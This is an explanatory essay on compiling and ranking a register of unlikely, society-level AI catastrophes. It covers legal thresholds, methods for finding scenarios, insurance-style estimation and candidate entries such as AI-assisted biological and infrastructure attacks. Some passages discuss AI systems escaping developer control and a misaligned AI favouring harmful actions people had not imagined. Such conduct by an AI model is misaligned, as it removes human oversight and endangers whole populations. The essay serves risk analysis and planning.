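# Unlikely but Catastrophic Harms from AI: How to List Them, Rank Them and Plan Against Them

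## What is a ranked register of unlikely AI catastrophes?

A risk register is a maintained list that uses a common format to give each risk an estimate, an owner and a planned response. Companies keep registers for large projects, and governments keep them for pandemics, floods and power failures. One example is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment. A ranked register of unlikely AI catastrophes applies the same format to harms from artificial intelligence that would strike whole societies, have little or no precedent, and may be improbable in any single year. It is meant to help people decide which of these harms to prepare for first, and to require them to write down why they expect the preparations to work.

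Each item on the list is an entry. A much shortened one, with invented figures, could read:

> Attackers use an AI model to break into the control systems of several utilities and cut electricity and water to a region of four million people for six days. Likelihood: a 2 percent chance of at least one such attack in the next two years. Severity: 120 deaths, 300 serious injuries, $700 million in damage. Owner: the energy department. Planned measure: utilities train staff to run pumps and substations by hand. Residual risk: a break-in is as likely as before, but the outage lasts one day and about 20 people die.

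The hazard, the thing that could cause harm, is an AI model good enough at hacking to help someone break into the computers that run a utility. Nobody can put a useful probability on a hazard by itself, because it could lead to almost anything. The scenario is narrower because it is a specific chain of events from a starting cause (the break-in) to a stated harm (six days without power and water, and the deaths that follow).

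Likelihood is the probability that the scenario happens at least once within a stated period. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) uses the word the same way. The longer the period, the higher the likelihood. A constant probability of 1 percent a year comes to 4.9 percent over five years and 26 percent over thirty (1 − 0.99³⁰), so two people can call the same scenario "1 percent" and "one in four" without disagreeing. British planners look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for deliberate attacks because, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), malicious threats can change much more quickly.

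Severity is how bad the harm is if the scenario happens, measured on a stated scale. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, summed over the possible outcomes, and sorting by it is the simplest way to rank a list. The example has an expected harm of 0.02 × 120, or 2.4 deaths. A scenario with a 0.1 percent likelihood and 50,000 deaths has an expected harm of 50 deaths and would rank far above it, so very unlikely entries can end up at the top.

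The owner is the body responsible for the entry. In the British system, government departments and agencies own the risks and have to assess them. Ownership needs care in the example because power and water often belong to different departments, and each may assume that the other has the plan. The mitigation theory is a testable argument for how a measure will lower likelihood or severity. In the example, the argument is that trained staff can restore supplies by hand while the computers are still down, which a utility can test with an exercise. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the planned measures are in place.

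### When a harm is society-level

A society-level harm falls on a population, or on the institutions it depends on, rather than on separate users. A chatbot that gives ten thousand people bad tax advice causes ten thousand harms to users. A week-long failure of the system that pays everyone's wages harms society, even if each person loses less money than those who got the bad advice.

British policy uses a similar test to define critical national infrastructure. The definition reproduced by NESO, the operator of Britain's electricity system, covers elements whose loss or compromise could do major damage to essential services, or could significantly affect national security or the functioning of the state. The example attack passes this test because of the damage it could do to essential services, whatever the death toll.

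A register can use economic damage as the test instead. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorted scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, using the economic threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events. They call anything below it a "deviation". Above it, "bounded" loss of control can still be contained, perhaps at great cost, while "strict" loss of control covers outcomes such as human extinction. They also grade each scenario by persistence, or how hard the harm is to stop once it has begun. That seems worth copying, because two events that do the same damage in their first week can differ greatly in whether anyone can stop them after that.

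### Rare, unprecedented, or of unknown probability

People often use "unlikely", "unprecedented" and "hard to estimate" as if they meant the same thing. A particular lottery combination may never have come up, yet anyone can work out its probability exactly. The first launch of a new rocket has no precedent and a fair chance of failing. A severe flood is rare in any one town, but hydrologists can estimate its frequency from river records.

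Whether an event has a precedent also depends on where one looks and how narrowly one describes it. Britain has never lost power nationwide, but other places have had failures on that scale. The Record points to South America in 2019, and the UK government's guide draws on the voltage surge that blacked out much of Spain and Portugal in 2025. Attackers have also tried to cause such disruption. NESO recounts that in December 2025 they targeted Polish energy systems through distributed energy resources, the small generators and storage units spread around a grid. In a register, that attack is a near miss, an event that followed part of a scenario but stopped before the severe harm.

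Lesser incidents are common. In a lecture reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the centre had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026. About three quarters of them had suspected links to states. An analyst can therefore count past cases of the early steps in the example scenario, but there is no such record for the complete chain, which starts with an AI model's help and ends with a region without water.

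For some scenarios, people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. Analysts call this deep uncertainty. A permanent seizure of power with the help of AI is a reasonable example. An unknown probability justifies only a wide range in the likelihood field, and it should not be treated as a small probability or as a reason for alarm.

### Where "catastrophic" begins

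There is no common threshold for "catastrophic", and definitions differ widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to spread their probability over five levels of severity for each of 24 kinds of AI risk. The top level, "catastrophic", starts above 1 million deaths or at $100 billion in losses. It also includes examples without numbers, such as power outages across several countries or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Power outages across several cities are only "severe", one level down.

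The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after pilot testing, partly because some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The "severe" level still stops at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that the anchors may not match one another. For example, a lasting authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

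American state law sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. These figures are 20,000 times lower in people and 100 times lower in money than those in the expert study.

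New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the original act set the threshold for catastrophe at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that lawmakers then replaced that definition with California's. The amended bill, published by the New York State Senate, adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage. California's threshold had also changed, from 100 people in an earlier draft of SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis, to 50 in the final law. Because these numbers came out of drafting and negotiation, a register should not treat them as findings about where catastrophe begins.

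Under both laws, the definition also depends on what the model does. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the example entry, people direct the attack and the model assists them. On a literal reading, the scenario therefore falls outside the definition, and it would even if the toll were 120,000 instead of 120. The laws do not define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether they cover an attack that people launch and then leave running.

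The British register scores impact from 1 to 5, with 5 as "catastrophic". It bases the score on the worst consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 edition rates a cyberattack on water infrastructure as 5 to 25 percent likely, with a "moderate" impact, which covers up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

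| Document | Where "catastrophic" begins | The example attack (120 deaths, 300 injuries, $700 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert study | More than 1 million deaths, or $100 billion, or several countries without power | Severe |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Over the numerical line, but probably outside the definition if people directed the attack |
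| UK register | Impact score of 5 out of 5 | Moderate on deaths and cost, possibly higher for lost services |

Some of the spread comes from the documents' different purposes. The state laws determine which dangers a developer must assess and disclose, so a low threshold suits them. The study had to separate two dozen risks, most of them already large. How risks are grouped also matters. In the 2026 British register, "water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water" has an impact of 5, while a cyberattack on water infrastructure is rated only moderate, though either could leave a large population without water. The safest course for an AI register is to record harm in plain units (deaths, injuries, money, people without water and for how long) and let readers apply whichever threshold they need.

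### Whether "unlikely" is the right word

Many specialists would object to the word "unlikely" in the name of such a register. The panel of Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 kinds of risk. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. On the British likelihood scale, the panel's 10 percent would score 4 out of 5 and the tournament estimates 1 or 2.

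Some of this gap comes from definitions, since at least one tournament reserved "catastrophe" for something like 800 million deaths. Some may also come from who answered. Saeri and colleagues note that their panellists are risk specialists without a forecasting record, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that domain experts often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled generalist forecasters do. How much each factor contributes is unclear.

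Even professional planners count a wide range of probabilities as "low". The top likelihood score in the British register starts at 25 percent, because its compilers regard everything in it as relatively unlikely. If an AI register admitted only improbable scenarios, its compilers would have to settle the experts' dispute over likelihood before they could list any. It is better to select scenarios for their severity and lack of precedent, and to have each entry record an estimate of its likelihood and the name of whoever made it.

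The panel's percentages cannot simply go into that field either, because they describe whole categories. The "weapons and cyberattacks" category, for example, ranges from national autonomous-weapons programmes to lone attackers with off-the-shelf tools. A single catastrophic scenario within a category cannot be more probable than catastrophe from the whole category, and it will usually be much less probable.

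### The fields of an entry

The British format is a sensible starting point. For each risk, it gives a scenario, a likelihood, an impact, some variations and the capabilities needed for response and recovery. Entries for AI scenarios need more information, mainly because their numbers rest on judgement and readers need to know who made those judgements.

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Name and date | A stable label, and the date of the last revision |
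| Hazard | The AI capability or use that could start the harm |
| Scenario | The chain from starting cause to stated harm, and where it ends |
| Variations | Milder, worse or differently caused versions |
| Likelihood | A probability or range, the period, the estimators, their method, and the safeguards they assumed |
| Severity | Each kind of harm in its own units, how long it lasts, and how hard it is to stop |
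| Precedent | Similar events and near misses, or a statement that there are none |
| Owner | One named body |
| Barriers | Measures that can stop the scenario at a particular step, and any single event that could defeat several of them |
| Mitigation theory | Why a planned measure should work, and what result would show that it does not |
| Residual risk | Likelihood and severity with the planned measures in place |
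| Response | What people would need in order to limit the harm and recover |
| Links | Other entries that this one could trigger, or that share its causes |
| Revision | Evidence that would change the estimate, and the next review date |
| Public version | What the published entry leaves out, and who can see the rest |

The safeguards an estimate assumes are easy to forget. The same panel put the probability of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent if institutions carry on as now and 12 percent if they take pragmatic measures, so a percentage recorded without its assumed safeguards is ambiguous. The likelihood field should also include the spread of opinion next to any average, because a 5 percent estimate that everyone shares calls for different planning from one that averages many zeros and a few 50s.

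Links between entries matter because an event may do its worst harm by triggering another. The UK government's guide describes a national power outage as the start of a "domino effect" through water, communications and transport. An entry's owner who counted only the hours without electricity would miss most of these effects.

Britain already leaves some highly sensitive risks out of its published register. A public entry on AI-assisted attacks needs to include enough detail for outsiders to debate the barriers to such attacks, without helping anyone get past them.

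## How can catastrophes that have never happened be listed?

Somebody has to think of a scenario before it can be given an owner and a likelihood. Flood planners can start from records of past floods, but AI catastrophes have left almost no records, so a compiler has to work from existing lists, reasoning or organised imagination. Each of these methods misses different things, and a careful compiler will use several.

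### Merging the lists that already exist

The easiest way to start is to collect the risks that others have already published. The largest collection is the *AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a free database run from MIT. To build it, the researchers searched academic databases for documents that classify AI risks, asked those documents' authors to suggest more, and checked which works the documents cited and which works cited them. They copied each risk into the database as its source presented it, with a quotation and page number.

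They then sorted the risks by "best-fit framework synthesis", which means choosing the existing classification that fits best, trying to place every risk in it, changing the categories wherever a risk does not fit, and repeating until they all do. One classification was not enough, because some sources listed broad causes (humans build a dangerous AI by mistake) and others listed specific hazards (noisy training data), so the Repository has two. The causal classification records whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The domain classification has seven subject areas, divided into 24 groups. The invented attack on power and water utilities would count as human, intentional and post-deployment, in the group for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

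The MIT AI Risk Repository grew from about 770 risks in 43 frameworks in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in 74 frameworks in December 2025, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out that the Repository keeps equivalent ideas from different frameworks as separate entries, so there are fewer distinct dangers than entries.

Removing duplicates can greatly shrink a list of risks. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) extracted 37,401 mentions of risk from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. After they removed duplicates, 2,863 distinct risks remained. Model cards repeat one another's text far more than research papers do, so removing duplicates would probably shrink the Repository by less.

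Merging works well for finding what a single author forgot. The average document in Slattery and colleagues' collection covers 8 of the 24 groups, and the fullest covers 19, so the full set is a good checklist. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) uses it as a checklist, mapping the risks that OpenAI prioritises for evaluation against all 24 groups.

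But a merged list also reflects its sources' priorities. Rao and colleagues compared the Repository with the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of actual harm. Researchers concentrated on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together account for fewer than 15 percent of incidents. The researchers gave less attention to malicious use and misinformation, which make up the largest share. It is unclear how much this matters for a register of unprecedented harms, since a database of incidents can include only what has already happened and reached the news.

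More seriously, a group such as "multi-agent risks" is only a heading, and somebody still has to write the scenarios under it.

### Describing a risk along dimensions and tracing its path

One way to turn headings into scenarios is to describe a known risk by its main features and then change them one at a time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses seven features, or dimensions. The right-hand column applies them to the utility attack.

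| Dimension | Options | The utility attack |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Intentional |
| Competency | The AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Succeeds |
| Entity | Humans, AI, or both | Both |
| Polarity | One AI agent, or several interacting | One |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades | Mostly direct |
| Reach | The harm stays with those involved, or spills over to others | Spills over |
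| Order | A first effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect | First |

Changing "intentional" to "unintentional" produces a scenario in which an AI agent that manages a utility's pumps shuts them down by mistake. Then changing "one agent" to "several" produces a scenario in which agents at neighbouring utilities react to each other's decisions until they all cut supply. Neither scenario has an attacker, so someone who started from a list of attacks could easily miss both.

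The options combine in 192 ways, and Chin examines six broad risks. Many of the remaining combinations will be impossible or dull, but a compiler can search them for further risks. Chin notes that people often neglect second-order effects, such as political breakdown after mass unemployment. The labels depend on judgement. Chin describes attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as harming mainly those directly involved in the activity, which seems wrong if the victims count as bystanders.

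Two analysts could therefore fill in the same table differently, and both versions are worth keeping if they suggest different scenarios.

Chin's second tool is pathway modelling, which traces a risk step by step from a hazard, through an event, to its consequences. Chin takes the method from earlier work and uses it because warnings about human extinction from AI are often vague about how today's systems would lead to it. In the utility attack, a model that is good at hacking leads to a break-in, the controls stop responding, staff cannot run the pumps by hand, taps run dry and people die. A barrier might be placed at each step. If nobody can fill in a step, the scenario may be impossible or merely poorly understood, and the entry should record which of these its writers believe.

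A single chain of events works well for describing an attack with few participants, but less well for cascades, where minor failures can combine in ways that no one chain captures. For cascades, Chin recommends techniques such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts.

### Working backwards from the outcome

A compiler can also start with the harm and work backwards to what would have to be true for it to happen. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* does this for existential catastrophes, excluding those in which an AI takes over. It first asks whether humans go extinct and, if so, whether weapons kill them directly. Extinction by weapons counts as "war" if it happens in an AI-driven war and as "decay" if it happens in another setting. Extinction that follows from a more fragile civilisation also counts as "decay".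 If humans survive, the next question is whether a permanent social order curtails their potential. An openly horrible order counts as "totalitarianism", and one that looks pleasant has its own category, which a compiler who started by listing attacks would probably miss.

A register needs to trace each catastrophe back to the practical conditions that would allow it. A region goes without water for six days only if the supply stops, the utility cannot restart it sooner, and nobody can bring in enough water from elsewhere. An attacker or a faulty software update could stop the pumps. Whatever the cause, restarting the supply depends on trained staff and spare parts. Engineers draw such conditions as fault trees and can attach probabilities to them.

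Working backwards from an outcome is good at finding accidental causes and conditions that several scenarios share, but it cannot find outcomes that nobody thought to start from. Martin's tree starts from existential catastrophe, so it would not include a six-day water failure.

### Crossing actors and targets in a grid

Filling in a grid makes people consider combinations they would not otherwise think of. Chin cites an earlier classification that crosses an AI's level of development (narrow, young or mature) with five kinds of agency, ranging from human action to no agency, which gives 15 boxes. For a register, the most useful axes are the actor, the AI capability, the target, and the failure that allows the harm.

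Whoever compiles the list chooses a few values for each axis, writes one sentence for each combination, and gives a reason for each one they strike out. The grid below pairs each of three actors with each of three targets. Each cell gives a capability, followed by a failure.

| Actor | Power and water | Payments | Public administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | Hacking; staff cannot run equipment by hand | Hacking; many banks depend on one supplier | Impersonation; officials have no second way to check an order |
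| A country's own government | Automated control; no court can reverse a cut-off | Mass surveillance; no law limits the freezing of accounts | Automated enforcement; no official remains who could refuse |
| AI agents, with no human intent to harm | Autonomous operation; agents at several utilities amplify each other's errors | Fraud screening; the same error blocks payments at many banks | Delegated decisions; nobody notices that the records are wrong |

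Most people would fill in the top row first. The middle row matters because governments compile most national registers and have little reason to list themselves as a cause of catastrophe.

Grids grow fast. Four capabilities and four failures, crossed with these actors and targets, give 144 combinations, and most of them are not worth a full entry. A grid also only combines what is already on its axes, so if nobody thought to list "food supply" as a target, the grid will not include a famine. Slow harms also fit badly, because they do not happen at a clear moment.

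### Dark speculation

All four methods produce scenarios but don't measure how much each one matters. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has proposed combining the search for scenarios with the work of insurance underwriters, who estimate losses. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) begins by dividing catastrophic events into three kinds: those that have already happened, those that have not happened but that people have imagined and recorded, and those that nobody has imagined, which the paper labels *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows".

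A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does. With advanced AI, analysts may not know what the harms are or how likely they are. They may also treat the worst event so far as the worst that could happen, a mistake the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. For example, a planner who made this mistake and had seen only one-day blackouts would not prepare for longer ones.

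Speculation moves events from the unimagined group into the imagined one before history does so. The procedure has six steps:

1. An agency writes one detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters estimate its probability over a given period, and the losses if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch real events and revise their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates into one figure for the risk that people can currently know about.
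5. It publishes the story and the revised estimates.
6. It writes another story, and the cycle repeats.

The story has to identify the people, machines and natural forces involved, and list every relevant step in order. To be useful for prevention, it must also include at least one point where a different action would have avoided the disaster. The agency writes the story but does not estimate its probability, so underwriters can treat a frightening story sceptically.

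The paper describes losses with a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance:

> X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), or the sum of Zᵢ from i = 1 to N(t)

Here X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and Zᵢ is the loss from the i-th catastrophe. Catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, λ, and one arrival does not change the chance of another. Each loss is drawn independently from the same distribution, with mean ξ and standard deviation σ. The total loss has mean λtξ and variance λt(σ² + ξ²).

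Suppose a kind of catastrophe happens on average once in 50 years, so λ is 0.02 a year, and the loss from each one has a mean and standard deviation of $10 billion. Over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.2 and the expected loss is $2 billion. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent. The variance of the total loss is 0.2 × (100 + 100) = 40, in squared billions of dollars, so the standard deviation is about $6.3 billion, about three times the expected loss. The most likely result is a decade without loss, and we would learn little from it about whether the estimate was right.

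The model also gives the expected loss that an analyst misses by not speculating. If the analyst still notices a fraction π of an imagined risk, their estimate of the expected loss is (1 − π)λξ a year lower than the speculator's. In the example, if π is one quarter, their estimate is $150 million a year lower than the speculator's $200 million. The gap is widest in the early rounds and narrows if the analyst learns over time.

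This result is weaker than it looks because the assumptions behind it make speculation almost bound to help. Carpenter and colleagues measure the shortfall against the speculator's own estimate and assume that the other analyst cannot do better. In their main treatment of error, they also assume that underwriters' mistakes about losses average out to zero. The model shows what good speculation would be worth, but we need empirical evidence to know whether people can speculate well.

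Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. Real attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new weakness, and damage to one system can spread to others, so catastrophes will not occur independently. A misaligned AI might favour harmful actions that humans had not yet imagined or prepared for. Malicious people could also learn from published stories, so the researchers suggest keeping some speculation private, though this would make it harder for outsiders to share and combine scenarios.

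They would keep commissioning stories as long as the expected benefit of another exceeds the cost of writing and underwriting it. That benefit includes better estimates and any new ideas for prevention. If new kinds of risk keep appearing, the exercise may never end.

### The terrorism-insurance precedent

The US government already does something similar for terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme that requires insurers to offer the cover and shares very large losses with them. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the Treasury has collected data from insurers every year since 2016. Since 2017, insurers have had to take part, and each year's data request has included a hypothetical attack.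 A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the scenario changes every year.

The Treasury specifies the place, the nature of the attack, the numbers of dead and injured, and the extent of the damage. Insurers then work out what they would owe under their current policies and how that would be split among themselves, their reinsurers and the government. The 2026 scenario combined a physical attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, with a cyberattack on the cloud services they support. Losses across the categories of insurer add up to about $14.6 billion, with about $12.9 billion from cyber losses and about $1.6 billion from property damage and workers' compensation. Considering only the physical damage and injuries at the data centres would therefore have captured roughly a ninth of the insured cost.

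*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government run a comparable exercise for AI catastrophes. It reports that at least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond to the terrorism data call, and that the programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. It also argues that repeating the exercise makes officials and insurers better at working together and at handling unfamiliar events.

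The obvious objection is that a terrorist attack usually damages one area, whereas an AI catastrophe might be global or set off others. Carpenter and colleagues reply that many AI scenarios would involve familiar losses, such as those from a cyberattack, so estimates from one exercise could help with the next. They add that terrorism also looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. This is a good argument for a trial, but it does not show that insurers could price a global cascade.

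A larger problem is that the Treasury asks insurers how much they would lose in an attack, but not how likely the attack is. The data call is therefore a precedent for only half of dark speculation. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving implausible catastrophes less weight, but that depends on underwriters judging probabilities well, which the data call does not test. The Treasury has separately used commercial software to simulate cyberattacks thousands of times and estimate how often losses would exceed a given level, though those frequencies come from the software's assumptions.

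Insured loss is also a narrow measure of severity. The Treasury excludes small insurers from the scenario question, and has left out liability claims in every year except 2020. Uninsured losses are not counted. An AI-assisted seizure of power might produce few claims, so a register that relied on insurers to estimate severity would rank it far too low. Insurers would be most useful for entries whose main harms are damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

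### Why a convincing story can mislead

A detailed story helps an underwriter estimate losses, but it can distort an estimate of probability. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on some utility in the next two years. If 40 percent of such attacks would cut both power and water, the probability of an attack that cuts both is 8 percent. If a quarter of those would last six days, the probability falls to 2 percent. If the story also names one of ten equally likely regions, it falls to 0.2 percent. Each detail makes the event less probable, yet the full story may feel more probable than the simple description because it is easier to picture. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

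Detail can also make a scenario seem too unlikely. An underwriter who takes every detail literally will give a story with a named street and a date a probability close to zero, and a whole class of similar attacks will then be dismissed from the register. Writing two texts prevents this. Estimators judge likelihood from a short definition of what counts, such as "any AI-assisted attack that leaves at least a million people without power and water for three days or more". They judge severity from the full story, which is one example from that class, along with some milder and worse variations.

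Someone compiling the list can test whether detail inflates the probability estimates by giving half the underwriters only the definition and the other half both the definition and the story. Both groups would estimate the probability of the defined class. If the second group's estimates were consistently higher, that would suggest the story had raised them.

Separating storytellers from underwriters helps only if the underwriters stay calm. Carpenter and colleagues consider a case in which anxious underwriters push an estimate past a "red line", the point at which a regulator would delay or ban a technology. They find this more likely in early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance a bad one. They also warn that storytellers may favour dramatic events, events like those they already know, or risks from their own field. Teams with different backgrounds reduce these biases but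 do not remove them.

### Merging scenarios that overlap

Using several methods together will produce many near-duplicate entries, and adding up their likelihoods overstates the total risk. For example, if an attack on power has a 3 percent likelihood, an attack on water has a 2 percent likelihood, and the chance of both is 1 percent, then the chance of at least one is 4 percent, but adding the two entries gives 5 percent. Carpenter and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, where they require that categories not overlap before anyone adds them up.

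Rao and colleagues offer a workable first pass for removing duplicates. Their software flagged pairs of risks with similar wording and similar meaning, and kept the longer version. This caught only some duplicates, so one author reviewed the rest by hand, a second checked each removal, and they discussed any disagreement. They were careful to keep details specific to particular models. Categories still overlapped. When a language model sorted the Repository's risks into the seven domains, its choices matched the human coders' 83 percent of the time, and many of the apparent errors were risks that fitted two domains equally well.

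For a register, similar wording matters less than whether the same plan would deal with both scenarios. The following rules seem reasonable:

1. Merge two scenarios if the same barriers would stop both and the same people would respond. Record the differences as variations.
2. Keep them apart if they need different prevention, even if the final harm is the same. An attack and a faulty update can both empty the taps, but a utility would prevent them in different ways. Link the entries so that they share one recovery plan.
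3. If one scenario is a step in another, keep both and count the shared harm once.
4. Save the original descriptions and the reason for each merger, so that a later reviewer can undo it.

### The scenarios that are still missing

None of these procedures can show that a list is complete. For example, the MIT AI Risk Repository had 56 frameworks and 23 groups of risks in December 2024, according to its *Repository Updates* (2024). A later update added a group for risks from interactions between AI agents, as Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* reports. By December 2025, the Repository had added 18 more frameworks, which brought the total to only 24 groups.

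Adding only one group is some evidence that published lists are converging, but it may not mean that the list is nearly complete. Their authors read each other's work, and the sorting method creates a new group only when a risk doesn't fit an existing one. The one addition was also a whole class of danger that had been missing from a review of 56 frameworks.

A method ecologists use to count fish can give a rough estimate of how many scenarios have been missed. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, two teams can list scenarios separately and see how many appear on both lists. If one lists 20, the other lists 25, and 10 appear on both, the estimated total is 20 × 25 ÷ 10, or 50. The teams have found 35 between them, so about 15 are missing. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario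 is equally easy to think of. But people with similar training tend to think of the same obvious scenarios and miss the same obscure ones, so the true number is probably higher.

Experts seem to accept that their categories have gaps. Martin describes a 2019 survey that asked researchers to assign probabilities to five AI risk scenarios and an "Other" option, which received a median of 20 percent. The researchers had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a seven-point scale, so the 20 percent figure is too unreliable to copy into a register, but it is still a good reason to give unlisted scenarios a probability above zero.

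A register should have a permanent "unlisted" entry for any society-level AI catastrophe that fits no other entry. It should give the entry's likelihood as a wide range and name the people who chose that range. Severity should stay blank because any figure would be invented, so the entry should stay out of the ranking. The measures planned for it should be ones that help in many emergencies, such as spare staff, backup communications and money that officials can spend quickly.

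The "unlisted" entry needs an owner who receives reports that do not fit anywhere else. Each year, the owner should count how many serious incidents and near misses matched no existing scenario. If three in ten matched none, the list has large gaps, however long it is. When a new scenario joins the register, the owner should also review the probability range for "unlisted", because some of that probability may now belong to the new entry. The range need not fall every time, since a surprising discovery can be a reason to expect more of them. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who speculate regularly may become overconfident and underestimate what they have not imagined.

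## Which AI catastrophes belong on the list?

The methods for finding scenarios can easily produce hundreds, which is too many for a first register. The eight below are a reasonable place to start. Each would harm a whole society through a chain of causes that people can describe, and there is published evidence about at least the first steps in each chain. They need different kinds of prevention, so it makes sense to list them separately.

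These eight categories are still broad, and whoever compiles the list would have to narrow them to specific events before anyone could estimate their likelihood. Two of them, the gradual loss of human influence and the breakdown of shared knowledge, are chronic risks, which build up over years. The other six are mostly acute risks, which would happen suddenly and need an emergency response.

How plausible each catastrophe looks depends partly on what people think AI is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, describes three views. People who see AI as a "mirage" think it is overhyped and worry about fraud, wasted money and premature use. Those who see it as a "normal technology" compare it to steam or electricity, powerful but manageable. Those who see it as an "autonomous power" think today's systems may lead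 to ones that escape human control. An AI-assisted attack is possible even if AI is only a normal technology. A simultaneous failure of AI systems is possible even if AI is a mirage, since companies could cause one by adopting unreliable products too early. Loss of control depends much more on the "autonomous power" view. A register can include all of these if each entry records which view it assumes.

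### An AI-assisted biological attack

The catastrophe starts when someone who wants to cause mass death uses an AI model to make up for expertise they lack. They obtain a dangerous pathogen and release it, and the disease spreads before health services recognise it. Recovery becomes hard once people are infecting each other in many countries, because isolating the first cases no longer helps.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers research published before December 2025. It reports that in one test, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In another study, people using AI systems without safeguards did substantially better at tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon than people who had only the internet. Several developers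 added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices acquire such weapons.

People who run AI companies also take this scenario seriously. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost every AI leader its journalists ask in private says they worry most about a killer pathogen. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with AI leaders at Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter calling for more safeguards. Axios describes the scenario as plausible but not likely.

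The doubts are mostly about the physical work. An attacker still has to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, and a model that gives good advice cannot do this for them. For legal and safety reasons, researchers rarely test the whole process, so they use harmless substitute tasks and guess how well the results apply to a real attack. Earlier studies of this kind found little or no benefit from AI, although they were small and used weaker models.

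Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on one of these barriers, "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people normally gain only by working in a laboratory. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. His success is a counterexample to the claim that individuals always fail at such work, but we can't infer from one case in chemistry how often someone would succeed with a pathogen. Controls on dangerous biological materials could also stop an attacker even after a model had helped them.

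### An AI-assisted attack on essential infrastructure

One possible catastrophe starts when criminals or a hostile state use AI to find weaknesses in the computers that run power, water, payments or hospitals. They break into several operators at once, services stop, and the shortages spread to other services that depend on them. Recovery becomes hard once backup supplies run out or operators have to replace damaged equipment that takes months to make.

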